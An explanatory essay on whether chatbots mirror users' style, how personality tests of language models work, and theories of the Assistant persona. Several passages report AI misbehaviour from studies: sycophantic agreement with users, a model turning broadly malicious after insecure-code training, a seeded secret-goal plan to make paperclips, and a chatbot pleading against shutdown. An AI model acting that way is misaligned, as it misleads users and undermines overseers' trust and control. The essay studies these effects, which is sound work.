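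A sudden change of subject would show whether only the latest message matters. After ten turns about a painful divorce, the user could ask for help with a spreadsheet. If only that request matters, the reply should return to the default at once, while the toy model predicts that it would go halfway back. The same test would work for style, with a user who switches from slang to formal prose mid-conversation.

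Drift along the axis differs from drift in style. In ordinary chat replies, the main directions of variation between roles explained only 19 to 34% of the variation in activations, and Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects content and syntax. A model could start using longer sentences without moving along the axis. The users in these conversations were also language models, although a person checked that the transcripts seemed natural.

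The researchers could also stop the drift. At each step, they measured how far the activations extended along the axis and raised any value that fell below a floor:

h′ = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation vector, v is the axis (with length 1) and τ is the floor. If h · v is 1 and τ is 3, the formula adds 2v to bring the value up to 3. If h · v is already above 3, nothing changes. On prompts that assigned the model a harmful persona, applying the floor reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering the model's scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. The floor constrains the persona but doesn't change the rest of the activations, so in principle a model could still match a user's register.

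### Long sessions with tools

An agent is a model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a file editor, and reading the results. After several hours, its context may consist mostly of code files, search results and its own notes, with only a few lines from the user. The files could then influence its style more than the user's messages do, especially when the system prompt includes an instruction to match them.

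Some changes in a model's manner depend on the length of the session and aren't evidence of mirroring. According to the Fable 5.1 guide, the model writes fewer progress updates than Fable 5 during long stretches of tool use, and the difference grows as the chain of tool calls gets longer. A user who writes short messages might think the model has become curt in response, when the cause is a default that depends on the task. Anthropic's overview of current models also lists "caution that builds up" as a topic on which Claude Fable 5.2 differs from its predecessors. The overview doesn't define the phrase, but it may mean that the model becomes more hesitant as it works.

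Compaction replaces old messages with a summary. For this step, Anthropic suggests an instruction that tells the model to keep what the user said "close to their own words" but lets it condense its own explanations to their conclusions. This would preserve some of the user's phrasing and remove most of the model's, so the model's earlier replies would have less influence on the style of later ones. However, the model also writes the summary, whose style may influence later replies too.

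### Memory and agreement

Memory features carry information from old conversations into new ones. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) describe a memory feature that works across ordinary chats and Cowork, the company's agent for office tasks. Since August 2026, users have been able to edit or delete each item. The feature is on by default for individual plans and off by default for organisations. It excludes sensitive topics such as health unless the user chooses to include them.

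A stored note can affect style in the same three ways as a system prompt. It can act as an instruction ("Prefers short answers"), describe a situation ("Is a nurse who works night shifts"), or provide a sample of style through its wording. If a model wrote the note, that wording mostly reflects the model's own style. A casual user's slang may therefore disappear from memory while a note that the user likes a casual tone remains. The next conversation may then open casually because of an instruction that the user never wrote.

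For this reason, earlier chats can influence a new one. Someone who wants to know how a model responds to a formal message needs to switch off memory, saved preferences and past-chat search. Otherwise, the reply may reflect months of informal conversation.

A longer history can also change what a model agrees with. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of conversations from 38 people to compare models' answers with and without this context. It measured how readily a model gave the user overly favourable answers and how much its answers reflected the user's point of view. The context generally made models more agreeable, and memory profiles that summarised the user caused the largest increases.

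The models reflected users' views more only when they could accurately infer those views from the context. Agreeableness didn't require knowing the user's views, because some models became more agreeable even after artificial conversations that didn't come from the user. The two kinds of sycophancy therefore probably have partly different causes.

Neither result shows whether the models also began to write like their users. Researchers could test this by giving a model two histories written by the same person in the same style, one about recipes and train times and the other full of political opinions. If both histories made the replies sound equally like the user, but only the political one changed the model's stated views, the model would be matching style and opinion separately.

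## Can a conversation or a questionnaire show a model's personality?

Someone who chats with an assistant every day may come to think of it as a warm character, or a blunt one. The reasoning behind that impression is roughly this:

1. The way people write reflects their traits, which are lasting tendencies such as warmth or caution.
2. This model writes warm replies.
3. Therefore, this model has a warm personality.

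Inferring that a model has a warm personality from its warm replies relies on the unstated premise that a model's style reflects its traits, as a person's does. Mirroring weakens this premise because a friendly user might have got warm replies from almost any model, even if style does reflect traits in people and the replies really are warm.

Even in people, style is an imperfect guide to personality traits. Chen and colleagues describe pronouns as the main markers of personality in ordinary language, but pronouns are also the words that users gradually came to use more like GPT-4o. A personality judgment based on a user's tenth message would therefore partly reflect the model's influence.

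People tend to underestimate how much a situation shapes what someone writes. In an experiment published in 1967, the psychologists Edward Jones and Victor Harris had students read essays for or against Fidel Castro and estimate each writer's true opinion. Some students learned that the writer had chosen which side to argue, and others that the writer had no choice. Even students who knew the writer had no choice thought the writers of pro-Castro essays were more favourable to Castro than the writers of anti-Castro essays.

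Unlike those students, a chatbot user isn't told that something outside the model influenced the style. The user may have prompted a warm tone just by writing a friendly message, and the developer may also have asked for warmth in the system prompt. Jones and Harris studied how people judge human writers' opinions, so their result only suggests that people would make the same mistake about a chatbot's tone.

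### How much evidence one reply provides

A reply can be evidence of a trait in the same way that "lol" was evidence of a casual exchange. Its strength is the likelihood ratio: the probability of the reply from a model with the trait, divided by its probability from a model without it. Suppose that a model is either warm or cool, and that the two kinds reply with these invented probabilities:

| Prompt | Reply | Probability if the model is warm | Probability if the model is cool | Likelihood ratio |
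|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | Warm | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.1 in favour of warm |
| Warm | Cool | 0.05 | 0.15 | 3 in favour of cool |
| Curt | Warm | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 in favour of warm |
| Curt | Cool | 0.40 | 0.90 | 2.25 in favour of cool |

A reply that goes against the tone of its context is stronger evidence of a model's personality than one that matches it. If half of all models are warm, a warm reply to a warm prompt raises the probability that the model is warm from 50% to only 53%, while a warm reply to a curt prompt raises it to 86%. Likewise, a cool reply is stronger evidence after a warm prompt than after a curt one.

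Evidence accumulates slowly if all the replies come from the same kind of prompt. Ten warm replies to ten warm prompts, each in a fresh conversation, have a combined ratio of 1.118¹⁰, or about 3. That is half the evidence of one warm reply to a curt prompt. Ten replies within one conversation provide even less, because they aren't independent.

Ignoring the prompts can make a user far too confident. Averaged over equal numbers of warm and curt prompts, the warm model replies warmly 77.5% of the time and the cool model 47.5% of the time, a ratio of 1.63. A user who always writes warmly but applies this average ratio to ten warm replies would put the odds at 134 to 1 in favour of a warm model, when the correct odds are 3 to 1.

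The ratio of 6 also holds only if there are no hidden instructions. If a system prompt requires warmth whatever the user writes, a cool model, like a warm one, may reply warmly to a curt message, and the ratio falls toward 1.

Some features of a chatbot's style are better evidence of its defaults than others. Chatbots hardly copy a user's slang, so a very casual reply more likely reflects a default style or an instruction than the user's influence. British spelling is weaker evidence of a default if the user also writes British English, because chatbots partly match it.

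### Giving a model a personality test

A questionnaire avoids some of these problems by giving every model identically worded questions. Most researchers use tests of the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel distressed). The model rates its agreement with statements such as "I worry about things", usually from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

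Psychologists judge a test by its reliability and its validity. A test is reliable if it gives consistent results, for example if someone's answers to different questions about worry agree. It is valid if it measures the trait it is supposed to measure. One sign of validity is that people who score high on one extraversion test also score high on another.

The leading case for testing models with questionnaires is *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, Nature Machine Intelligence, 2025). An earlier version, *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), describes the method. The researchers repeatedly gave 18 models two personality tests and 11 tests of related characteristics, then checked whether the scores agreed as they do in people. According to *Persistent Instability in LLM's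 Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues), the results were comparable in reliability to human assessments, but only with particular prompts.

The study evaluated how well models emulate human traits, which a model can do without having one personality of its own. An actor could answer consistently as an anxious clerk and then just as consistently as a fearless explorer. In *'Personality test' shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, an article from St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García says that models can "reliably change how they mimic personality depending on the user". A model's answers can therefore be reliable even when context strongly influences them.

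*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence that scores are stable. The researchers gave nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, seven questionnaires with 157 questions in total. Each model took all of them five times in English and five times in Chinese. A classifier identified the model from its answers in a new run about 84% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. When trained on answers in one language and tested on the other, it was still right up to 78% of the time.

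The pattern of unanswered questions was also enough on its own to identify the model about 67 to 78% of the time. The researchers recorded a question as unanswered if the model gave no valid answer after five attempts, for instance because it refused or said that the question didn't apply to an AI. This happened with 2% of questions for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Each question came in a new conversation with the same instructions, so the repeated runs mostly measure the effect of chance. They can't show how a model would answer after a friendly chat or an argument. When Shao and colleagues used a second version of the instructions, the GPT-5.4 models' scores changed little, but some other models' scores changed more. The researchers collected the second set of answers about two months later, so updates to the models may explain part of the change.

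A pattern of answers can be distinctive enough to identify a model without being a personality. Shao and colleagues interpret the profiles as regularities in responses, not as human-like traits.

### Traits and response bias

A preference for high or low numbers, whatever the question, could make a model recognisable. Psychologists call this response bias. To detect it, they include reverse-keyed statements, where agreement indicates less of the trait. For example, agreeing with "I keep my cool" indicates less neuroticism.

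Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use a simple model of how answers arise:

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

Here m is the middle of the scale, θ is the trait and b is the response bias. The sign k is +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. A high trait therefore pushes the two kinds of answer in opposite directions, while a bias pushes both in the same direction. Averaging the answers of each kind makes it possible to estimate both:

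trait = m + (ordinary average − reverse-keyed average) / 2

bias = (ordinary average + reverse-keyed average) / 2 − m

Suppose a person answers 4 to "I worry about things" and 2 to "I keep my cool" on a scale from 1 to 5. The person's trait estimate is 4 and their bias is 0. A model that answers 4 to both statements has a trait estimate of 3, the middle of the scale, and a bias of 1. A test with only the statement about worry would make the person and the model look equally anxious.

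Meyer and colleagues compared 56 chat models with almost 21,000 people on a 300-item Big Five test. People who agreed more with the ordinary statements agreed less with the reverse-keyed ones, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 for the five traits. Among the models, the correlations were positive, between 0.61 and 0.81. If ρ is the correlation, the share of the differences that comes from bias is

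bias share = (1 + ρ) / 2

Across the five traits, bias accounted for 81 to 90% of the differences between models, compared with 9 to 16% of those between people. For neuroticism, ρ was 0.68 among models, which gives bias a share of 84%.

Bias can also make a test look reliable. Meyer and colleagues examined 29 questionnaires and behavioural tasks, including choices between lotteries where the riskier option could be A or B. The models' answers were highly consistent on tests with few or no reverse-keyed items, but consistency fell to around zero on balanced tests. The correlation between consistency and the proportion of reverse-keyed items was −0.95. High reliability is therefore not enough to show that a model has the trait named in the test. Shao's classifier may also have recognised some models by their biases, since Meyer and colleagues found that these are stable within a model.

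Half of the 46 open models in the sample were small, with at most 7.5 billion parameters. Five models gave the same number to every statement in the Big Five test, but the correlations stayed positive without them. The ten commercial models were less biased than the open ones. On a common scale, bias across tests averaged 0.23 for commercial models and 0.48 for open models, compared with 0.09 for the average person. Meyer and colleagues tested too few commercial models to draw separate statistical conclusions about them.

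The shares of 81 to 90% describe differences between models, so they can be high even if each model has a stable trait. For example, if post-training made every model equally agreeable, most of the remaining differences would come from bias. This doesn't seem to be the main explanation here, because most models' trait estimates were close to the middle of the scale.

### Changing the order and wording of the questions

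Tosato and colleagues tested how much the answers depend on details that shouldn't matter. They gave a Big Five test and a test of three "dark" traits, such as narcissism, to open models with 1 billion to 671 billion parameters. Each model answered the questions in 250 random orders and, in a separate experiment, answered up to 100 rewordings of each question. In most experiments, the researchers set the temperature to 0 to minimise random variation.

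Reordering the questions changed the answers, sometimes substantially. This was possible only because the earlier questions and answers stayed in the context window. The test was therefore a conversation that influenced the model, and asking the same questions in a different order gave the model a different context for most of its answers.

Larger models were more consistent, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Tosato and colleagues call this substantial instability, but it may be less serious than it sounds. A model that answered 4 in nine orders out of ten and 3 in the other would have a standard deviation of 0.3 on that question. If the answers to nine such questions varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of only 0.1, but an early answer in a conversation can push several later ones in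 the same direction.

Keeping the earlier questions and answers in the context made models with fewer than 50 billion parameters more variable and larger models less variable, though the larger group had only four models. Their greater consistency could come from a more stable persona, or from continuing the pattern of the earlier answers. Larger models also had more extreme scores, which can limit variation because an answer already at 5 cannot go higher.

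Replacing statements about human experience with ones suited to a language model, such as changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", left the variation in answers about the same. Having models reason in writing before they answered generally increased the variation, perhaps because they produced different justifications on different runs.

Ordinary conversation can also shift a model's answers. In *Stick to your Role!* (2024), researchers had models play fictional characters and real people, hold short conversations on different topics, and then answer a questionnaire about personal values. They checked whether the characters ranked in the same order on each value after different conversations, such as whether the one who cared most about tradition after one conversation still did after another. All the models were less stable than people, though they are now old.

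### Do the answers predict behaviour?

A questionnaire could still be useful if its scores predicted what a model does. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared the self-descriptions of 12 chat models with their behaviour. In one task, a model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earned points and bad cards lost them. In another, it answered a moral dilemma, then saw the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. Changing its answer to agree with the user counted as sycophancy. Other tasks measured stereotyping and how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

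Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of these, 52% went in the direction that psychologists expect in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. When the researchers told models to be agreeable, the models described themselves as much more agreeable, but their sycophancy changed little and inconsistently.

This doesn't rule out a connection between the questionnaire and conversational style. The tasks measured choices, and a model told to be agreeable may have disagreed with the user in a much friendlier tone. *Stable Personas* (2026) provides some evidence about manner. When models played strong personas, their self-descriptions hardly changed between the 6th and 18th turns of a conversation, but observers rated the personas as noticeably weaker. A model can therefore keep describing itself the same way while its persona becomes less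 visible in its replies.

Big Five scores are also weak predictors of specific behaviour in people. Most of the same researchers addressed this objection in a follow-up. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, note that the correlation between a broad trait and a particular behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20 in humans. They therefore replaced broad statements about being cautious with specific ones, such as an intention to turn over cards carefully in this game. They tested 11 models, either in one conversation that contained both the questionnaire and the task, or in two separate conversations. These are the average correlations between what models said about a behaviour and what they did:

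| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Within the same conversation, the specific questions predicted behaviour about as well as they do in people, with an average correlation of 0.40. The correlations for the best Big Five traits were only 0.06 to 0.07. The earlier study may therefore have failed partly because it asked about traits that were too broad.

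For sycophancy, though, the correlation disappeared in separate conversations. The models' self-descriptions stayed fairly consistent between the two arrangements, but their behaviour changed. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire, while still in the context window, had influenced the behaviour. Similarly, if a user asks an assistant whether it is blunt and it answers "yes", the question may have caused the bluntness that follows.

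Honesty held up better, which fits the idea that training shaped both the self-description and the behaviour. In both arrangements, the more strongly a model said it intended to avoid stereotypes, the more stereotyped its associations were on a test of implicit bias. Models also differed widely, and only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive overall correlation when the conversations were separate.

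Researchers still disagree about questionnaires. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports coherent and relatively stable profiles, but acknowledges that these may reflect common patterns of language and leaves comparison with behaviour to other work. On present evidence, a questionnaire can distinguish between models under fixed conditions, but its scores are a poor basis for predicting how a model will treat a particular user.

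### Separating the model from its context

A better study would measure the replies themselves while varying both the model and the style of the context. Suppose that raters score the warmth of two models' replies from 0 to 100, with these average results:

| | Warm context | Cold context | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 30 | 55 |
| Model B | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| Average | 70 | 40 | 55 |

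Models A and B have the same average warmth, but they respond to context very differently. Someone who tested them only in warm contexts would conclude that A is warmer, and would conclude the opposite after testing only in cold ones.

To describe this, researchers can divide each score into parts:

score = overall average + model + context + interaction + noise

The model part is zero because both models average 55. The context part is +15 in warm contexts and −15 in cold ones. Adding these parts to the average gives 70 for A in a warm context, but its actual score is 80. The difference of 10 is the interaction, which measures how a model departs from the usual response to a context. For A in cold contexts, the interaction is −10. For B, it is −10 in warm contexts and +10 in cold ones.

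The variance from each source is the average of its squared parts. Context contributes 15², or 225, and the interaction contributes 10², or 100, for a total of 325. Context therefore accounts for 69% of the variance, the interaction for 31% and the model alone for none. A study that reported only each model's average would miss the entire difference between these two models.

Separating the interaction from noise requires repeated samples. A's score changes by 50 points between contexts and B's by 10, a difference of 40. If individual replies vary with a standard deviation of 15, one reply in each of the four conditions would give this difference a standard error of 30, so it could easily be due to chance. With 25 replies in each condition, the standard error would be 6.

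The study would also need many tasks, because a model might be warm when it comforts someone and cool when it corrects a spreadsheet. Each task should appear in every context style, with everything else held fixed, as in a test for mirroring. Raters should see the replies without the user's messages or the models' names, since a neutral reply could seem warm next to a curt message. Researchers could then estimate the probabilities in a likelihood ratio from the results instead of inventing them.

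In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) divided variance in a similar way, but with single words instead of conversational contexts. They had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 qualities, such as how exciting, concrete or moral each word seemed. They collected each rating five times to estimate the noise. Differences between words on which the models agreed accounted for 32.1% of the variance on average. The interaction between model and word accounted for 16.9%, and the rest came from noise and from models' general preference for high or low ratings.

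The interaction ranged from 4.8% for how pleasant a word seemed to 34.0% for how strongly it suggested a gender. A model's unusual ratings on 13 of the qualities predicted its unusual ratings on the remaining one better than other models' unusual ratings did, so the models differed in ways that response bias and chance can't explain. By contrast, Meyer and colleagues, including Wulff, found mostly bias in personality tests. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences between models' ratings persist when the words appear in context, and whether they predict anything about a model's behaviour.

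## Does a model have a character that stays the same across contexts?

An assistant that jokes with one user and writes stiffly to another could have a single character that adapts to whoever it is talking to, as most people do. It could also have no character of its own, or a different one in each conversation. All three views have defenders, and they lead to different expectations about which parts of a reply should mirror the user.

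### A mirror of the user

The simplest view is that a language model reflects the intelligence and beliefs of its interviewer. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski raised this possibility in *Large Language Models and the Reverse Turing Test* (2023). In a Turing test, a human judge talks to someone unseen and tries to work out whether it is a machine. If Sejnowski is right, a conversation with a language model may test the human instead, and from the transcript we learn more about the interviewer than about the model.

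His evidence was three interviews with early models that led to very different conclusions. In one, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked GPT-3 absurd questions, such as the world record for walking across the English Channel, and got absurd answers. In another, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine asked the company's LaMDA model leading questions about whether it was sentient, and its replies convinced him that it was. But the interviewers used different models as well as different questions, so the interviews can't show how much of the difference came from the interviewer.

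Evidence on style suggests that models do more than mirror their context. If a model only mirrored, its replies to two very different people should resemble each person's writing more than they resemble each other. But Sun and colleagues could usually tell which model had written a reply, even when the prompts came from a wide range of real users, and Kou and colleagues found that chatbots hardly copy informal English. Mirroring better describes some opinions, since Jain and colleagues found that models' answers can move toward a user's views when the context reveals them.

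### Characters in a simulation

*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, compares a base model to the laws of physics, which have no personality but can produce people who do. The characters in the model's text are like the things that happen under those laws. Jacob Andreas's *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) makes the related argument that a model that predicts text well has to infer something about the beliefs and goals of whoever wrote it. For example, Marks and colleagues had the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a story in which David secretly wants the same job as his former colleague Linda and gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model had to keep track of what each of them knew and wanted.

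In *Role Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) apply this idea to chatbots. They recommend describing a chatbot as playing a role, which lets people use everyday words such as "believes" without ascribing human characteristics that the model lacks. They describe apparent deception and apparent self-awareness in the same way. For instance, a chatbot that pleads not to be switched off may be playing the threatened computer found in many science fiction stories.

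The best-known illustration from Shanahan and colleagues is a game of twenty questions. The chatbot says it has thought of an object, answers the player's questions and finally names the object. If the player regenerates that final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. A person would have chosen one object at the start, but the model had only a range of objects that were still possible. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that the same is true of the chatbot's character, since many characters could have written the early part of a conversation and each new reply rules some of them out. A model that reasons in writing can avoid the problem in the game by writing down an object before the first question, as long as the note stays in its context.

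On this view, whether a reply matches the user's style depends on the scene. A simulated friend would pick up the user's slang, while a simulated complaints department would stay formal. The view fits base models well, but it is hard to refute because some character might have written any given reply. It also doesn't explain by itself why a chat assistant uses the same phrases in many different scenes.

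### The Assistant as a selected character

The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues set out in the essay of that name, adds an explanation for this consistency. In pretraining, a model learns to simulate a huge range of personas. Post-training then serves as evidence about one of them, the Assistant. If x is a prompt in the training data and y is the response that training rewards, the proposal amounts to this:

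p(persona | training) ∝ p(persona) × Π p(y | x, persona)

Here, ∝ means "is proportional to", and Π multiplies the probabilities for all the training examples. This is Bayes' rule again, with personas as the sources and training examples as the text. The result is still a distribution over possible Assistants, and the conversation narrows it further. Marks and colleagues therefore don't claim that the Assistant is one coherent persona in every context.

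The first of three kinds of evidence for the persona selection model comes from surprising results of further training. Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, and it began to express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. Another model, which they trained to use archaic names for birds, sometimes answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, for example by claiming that the United States had 38 states. The persona selection model explains both results by what the training text suggests about its writer. Someone who writes insecure code unasked is more likely to be malicious, and someone who uses archaic bird names is more likely to be living in the 19th century. When the user's prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the same training no longer made the model broadly malicious, which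 fits this explanation because writing insecure code on request is only evidence of following instructions.

The second kind of evidence is behaviour that fits a character from the training text better than it fits a computer program. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. When researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, with words about a secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a stock example of a dangerous AI's goal. It is hard to see why post-training would have rewarded any of this.

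The third kind of evidence comes from inside the network. Many of the features that represent characters in pretraining text also affect the Assistant. In GPT-4o, for example, a feature that responds to quotations from morally dubious characters controlled how far the model misbehaved after training on bad data. The Assistant Axis of Lu and colleagues exists in base models too, where it seems to represent helpful human characters. Marks and colleagues warn that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make this evidence look stronger than it is.

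The persona selection model makes the distinctive prediction that mirroring a user's style could also change the model's other traits. If a casual message makes a casual Assistant more likely, other traits could come with the casual manner, just as the bird names brought in other traits of their century. A conversation full of slang might then change how cautious the model is or how much it seems to know. *Dialect vs Demographics* reports a possible example, in which models almost never refused requests in dialect, though poor safety training for dialect would explain that equally well. A fair test would change only the user's style and measure traits unrelated to style.

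### An argument about prediction

A commenter on the essay by Marks and colleagues objected that the theory could also have explained the opposite results. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so if training on such code had left the model well-meaning, the theory's supporters could have cited that fact. One author replied that careless people don't usually insert flaws for no apparent reason, as happens in the training examples, and that the theory predicts only that malice will increase, even if it was rare to begin with.

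An example with invented numbers shows why they disagreed. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 programmers is malicious, and that malicious ones are 20 times as likely to write a particular flaw. Finding one such flaw raises the probability that the programmer is malicious from 0.1% to about 2%. This roughly 20-fold increase fits the reply, but the programmer is still almost certainly well-meaning, which fits the objection.

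The calculation also raises a problem that neither side mentioned. If each flaw counted as independent evidence, a second would raise the probability of malice to 29% and a third to 89%. After thousands of examples, a Bayesian choosing only between these two personas would be certain of malice. Yet according to the reply, broadly malicious behaviour is quite rare in these models. Other personas may explain the flaws just as well, such as a sarcastic one or one that is malicious only about code, or training may change the model much less than exact Bayesian updating would. In either case, the theory explains the direction of the change better than its size.

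As the commenter conceded, the bird names are harder to explain after the fact because few modern people use them. Even so, predictions published before the experiment would give the theory more support.

### What the Assistant may not explain

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour comes from the Assistant persona. They describe several possibilities, and the last column of this table applies each one to a model that writes casually to a casual user:

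| View | What controls the behaviour | Why the model writes casually |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | The network only runs the simulation, and any goals belong to the Assistant | The Assistant adapts its manner |
| Router | A simple mechanism chooses which persona to simulate | The mechanism switches to a casual persona |
| Actor | Another humanlike persona plays the Assistant | The actor adjusts the performance |
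| Shoggoth (a monster from horror fiction) | The network has alien goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask | Casual writing serves those goals |

One experiment suggests that the Assistant's preferences also affect text it writes in the user's voice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given an unfinished user message about a coin flip, in which heads meant a harmless probability puzzle and tails meant a request to help poison a city's water supply. When the model completed the message, it continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks, some with the two sides of the coin swapped, it favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred. The base model gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

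A neutral simulator should have predicted a fair coin. The result is evidence against the strictest version of the operating system view, but it doesn't show which of the other views is right. The Assistant's traits might influence everything the model writes, or the network itself might have acquired the preferences. But the trained model still behaves like a base model in most text outside a chat. When Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat markers, it treated the request as part of a data file and completed the file.

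The router matters most for mirroring because it could make an assistant seem to adapt even though none of its personas does. Suppose post-training taught a model to use a casual persona with casual users and a formal persona with formal ones. Its replies might look exactly like those of one flexible character, so researchers would have to look for differences other than style. Marks and colleagues give the example of a model that switches from Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If a model didn't know things in casual conversations that it knew in formal ones, that would suggest it was switching personas.

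### Does a model have a model of itself?

The philosopher David Chalmers rejects the comparison with acting. According to *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, he argued in a debate on Twitter that Claude "doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant". An actor who plays a chess champion may not know the rules of chess, but a program that carries out every step of playing chess is playing it. Similarly, a model that does everything the Assistant is supposed to do may not be pretending.

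Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote the persona selection essay, answered with a counterexample. A model can also complete a transcript in which someone asks John F. Kennedy when he was born and Kennedy answers 1917. It would be odd to claim that the model realises Kennedy. If it realises only its own idea of Kennedy, that sounds much like playing him, and the model might be playing the Assistant in the same way.

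If the Assistant claims that it corrects mistakes politely, the truth of the claim depends on its own behaviour, whereas nothing the model does can change whether Kennedy was born in 1917. Training can therefore make the Assistant's description of itself and its behaviour match. A model that learned from such training would have a self-model, a representation of its own traits that it uses to predict and guide what it does.

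Such a self-model need not match any character from pretraining. Another commenter on the essay by Marks and colleagues described a version of this idea from the forecast *AI 2027*. In that account, a base model can simulate any author, depending on clues in the text. Alignment training fixes some of the settings that specify the author, so the model forms an identity. Later training gradually distorts this identity instead of switching the model to another persona. One of the essay's authors replied that the first part fits the persona selection model and that the two accounts would be hard to tell apart later on.

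If post-training fixes some settings and leaves others open, context should easily change the open ones, such as punctuation, and hardly change the fixed ones, such as being an AI. Earlier studies of features inside the network give this a little support. They found that only a small fraction of features, under 1% in one study, were specific to post-trained models, but these often concerned refusals, false information or questions about the model's emotions. However, Lu and colleagues found that therapy-like conversations can shift a model away from its usual persona, so the fixed settings can't be completely fixed.

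### A different agent in each conversation

Chalmers also asks what a user is talking to. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) lists four candidates that Chalmers considers: the model itself, the hardware running it, a virtual instance of the model, and the thread of the conversation. In the abstract of his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that users talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation. He calls them quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs. Roughly, a system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour makes sense on the assumption that it has the belief, whether or not it has a mind.

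If he is right, two people who chat with the same model are talking to two agents, which may have different beliefs. Simon, a commenter on the newsletter pauldfr, makes a similar point. He worries that people talk of role play because they are looking for one set of beliefs for a whole model, when they should ascribe beliefs to the separate agent in each conversation.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that the lasting conversation partner is an illusion, because different machines may compute successive replies and nothing need stay running in between. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* answers with Chalmers's argument that an Amazon shopping cart is a real virtual object that customers can rely on, even though its contents also depend on computers in many places. Congdon instead criticizes Chalmers for concentrating on the mechanics of the interaction and neglecting phenomenology,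 or what experience is like.

The cart argument, if it succeeds, shows that the partner exists but not that its character stays the same. A thread can continue while its character changes, for instance when the user switches models halfway through, and two separate threads can have the same character. On Chalmers's view, a style that an assistant picked up from a user would belong to the agent in that thread, and we shouldn't expect it in the next thread unless a memory feature carried it over. The question about character is then whether the many agents that one model produces have anything in common.

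### Character as a pattern of responses

Psychologists faced a similar problem with people. Walter Mischel pointed out in 1968 that people behave much less consistently across situations than broad words such as "aggressive" or "honest" suggest. He and Yuichi Shoda later argued that much of the consistency is in how a person's behavior changes from one situation to another. They described a personality partly by its if–then profile, such as "if an adult warns him, he gets angry; if another child teases him, he walks away". They observed children at a summer camp and found that their profiles were fairly stable. Two children could be aggressive equally often and still differ reliably in what provoked them.

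*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model's persona in much the same way, as the hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's texts. A persona's values must be consistent, but its behaviour can vary. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends can have a single persona, because the persona and the situation together predict the behaviour.

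That last condition is too easy to meet on its own. Any computer program's output depends predictably on the program and its input, and we wouldn't ascribe a character to a spelling checker. A profile should also differ from the usual response to the same situations, and it should stay the same when someone measures it again. These invented warmth ratings, from 0 to 100, show how to check both:

| Situation | Average of many models | One model, first test | Same model, second test |
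|---|---|---|---|
| User reports a death | 80 | 90 | 88 |
| User asks for a spreadsheet formula | 40 | 30 | 28 |
| User tells a joke | 65 | 70 | 71 |
| User insults the model | 45 | 40 | 43 |

Almost any two models would have similar raw scores, because nearly all models respond more warmly to a death than to a spreadsheet. Subtracting the average across models leaves +10, −10, +5 and −5 in the first test and +8, −12, +6 and −2 in the second. These sets of differences have a correlation of 0.96, so this model differs from the average consistently. A real study would need many more situations, and some should be new situations where the researchers predict the model's scores in advance.

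The main experiment by Minder and colleagues tests something close to this for values. They wrote a constitution of moral guidelines and had another model comment on about a tenth of the pretraining documents in the first person, as a character who follows it. Half of these documents were harmful and half were harmless, so the character had to respond to very different situations with the same values. The researchers trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. They included the comments throughout pretraining for some models, only in the last stage for others, and not at all for the rest. They then gave all the models the same post-training.

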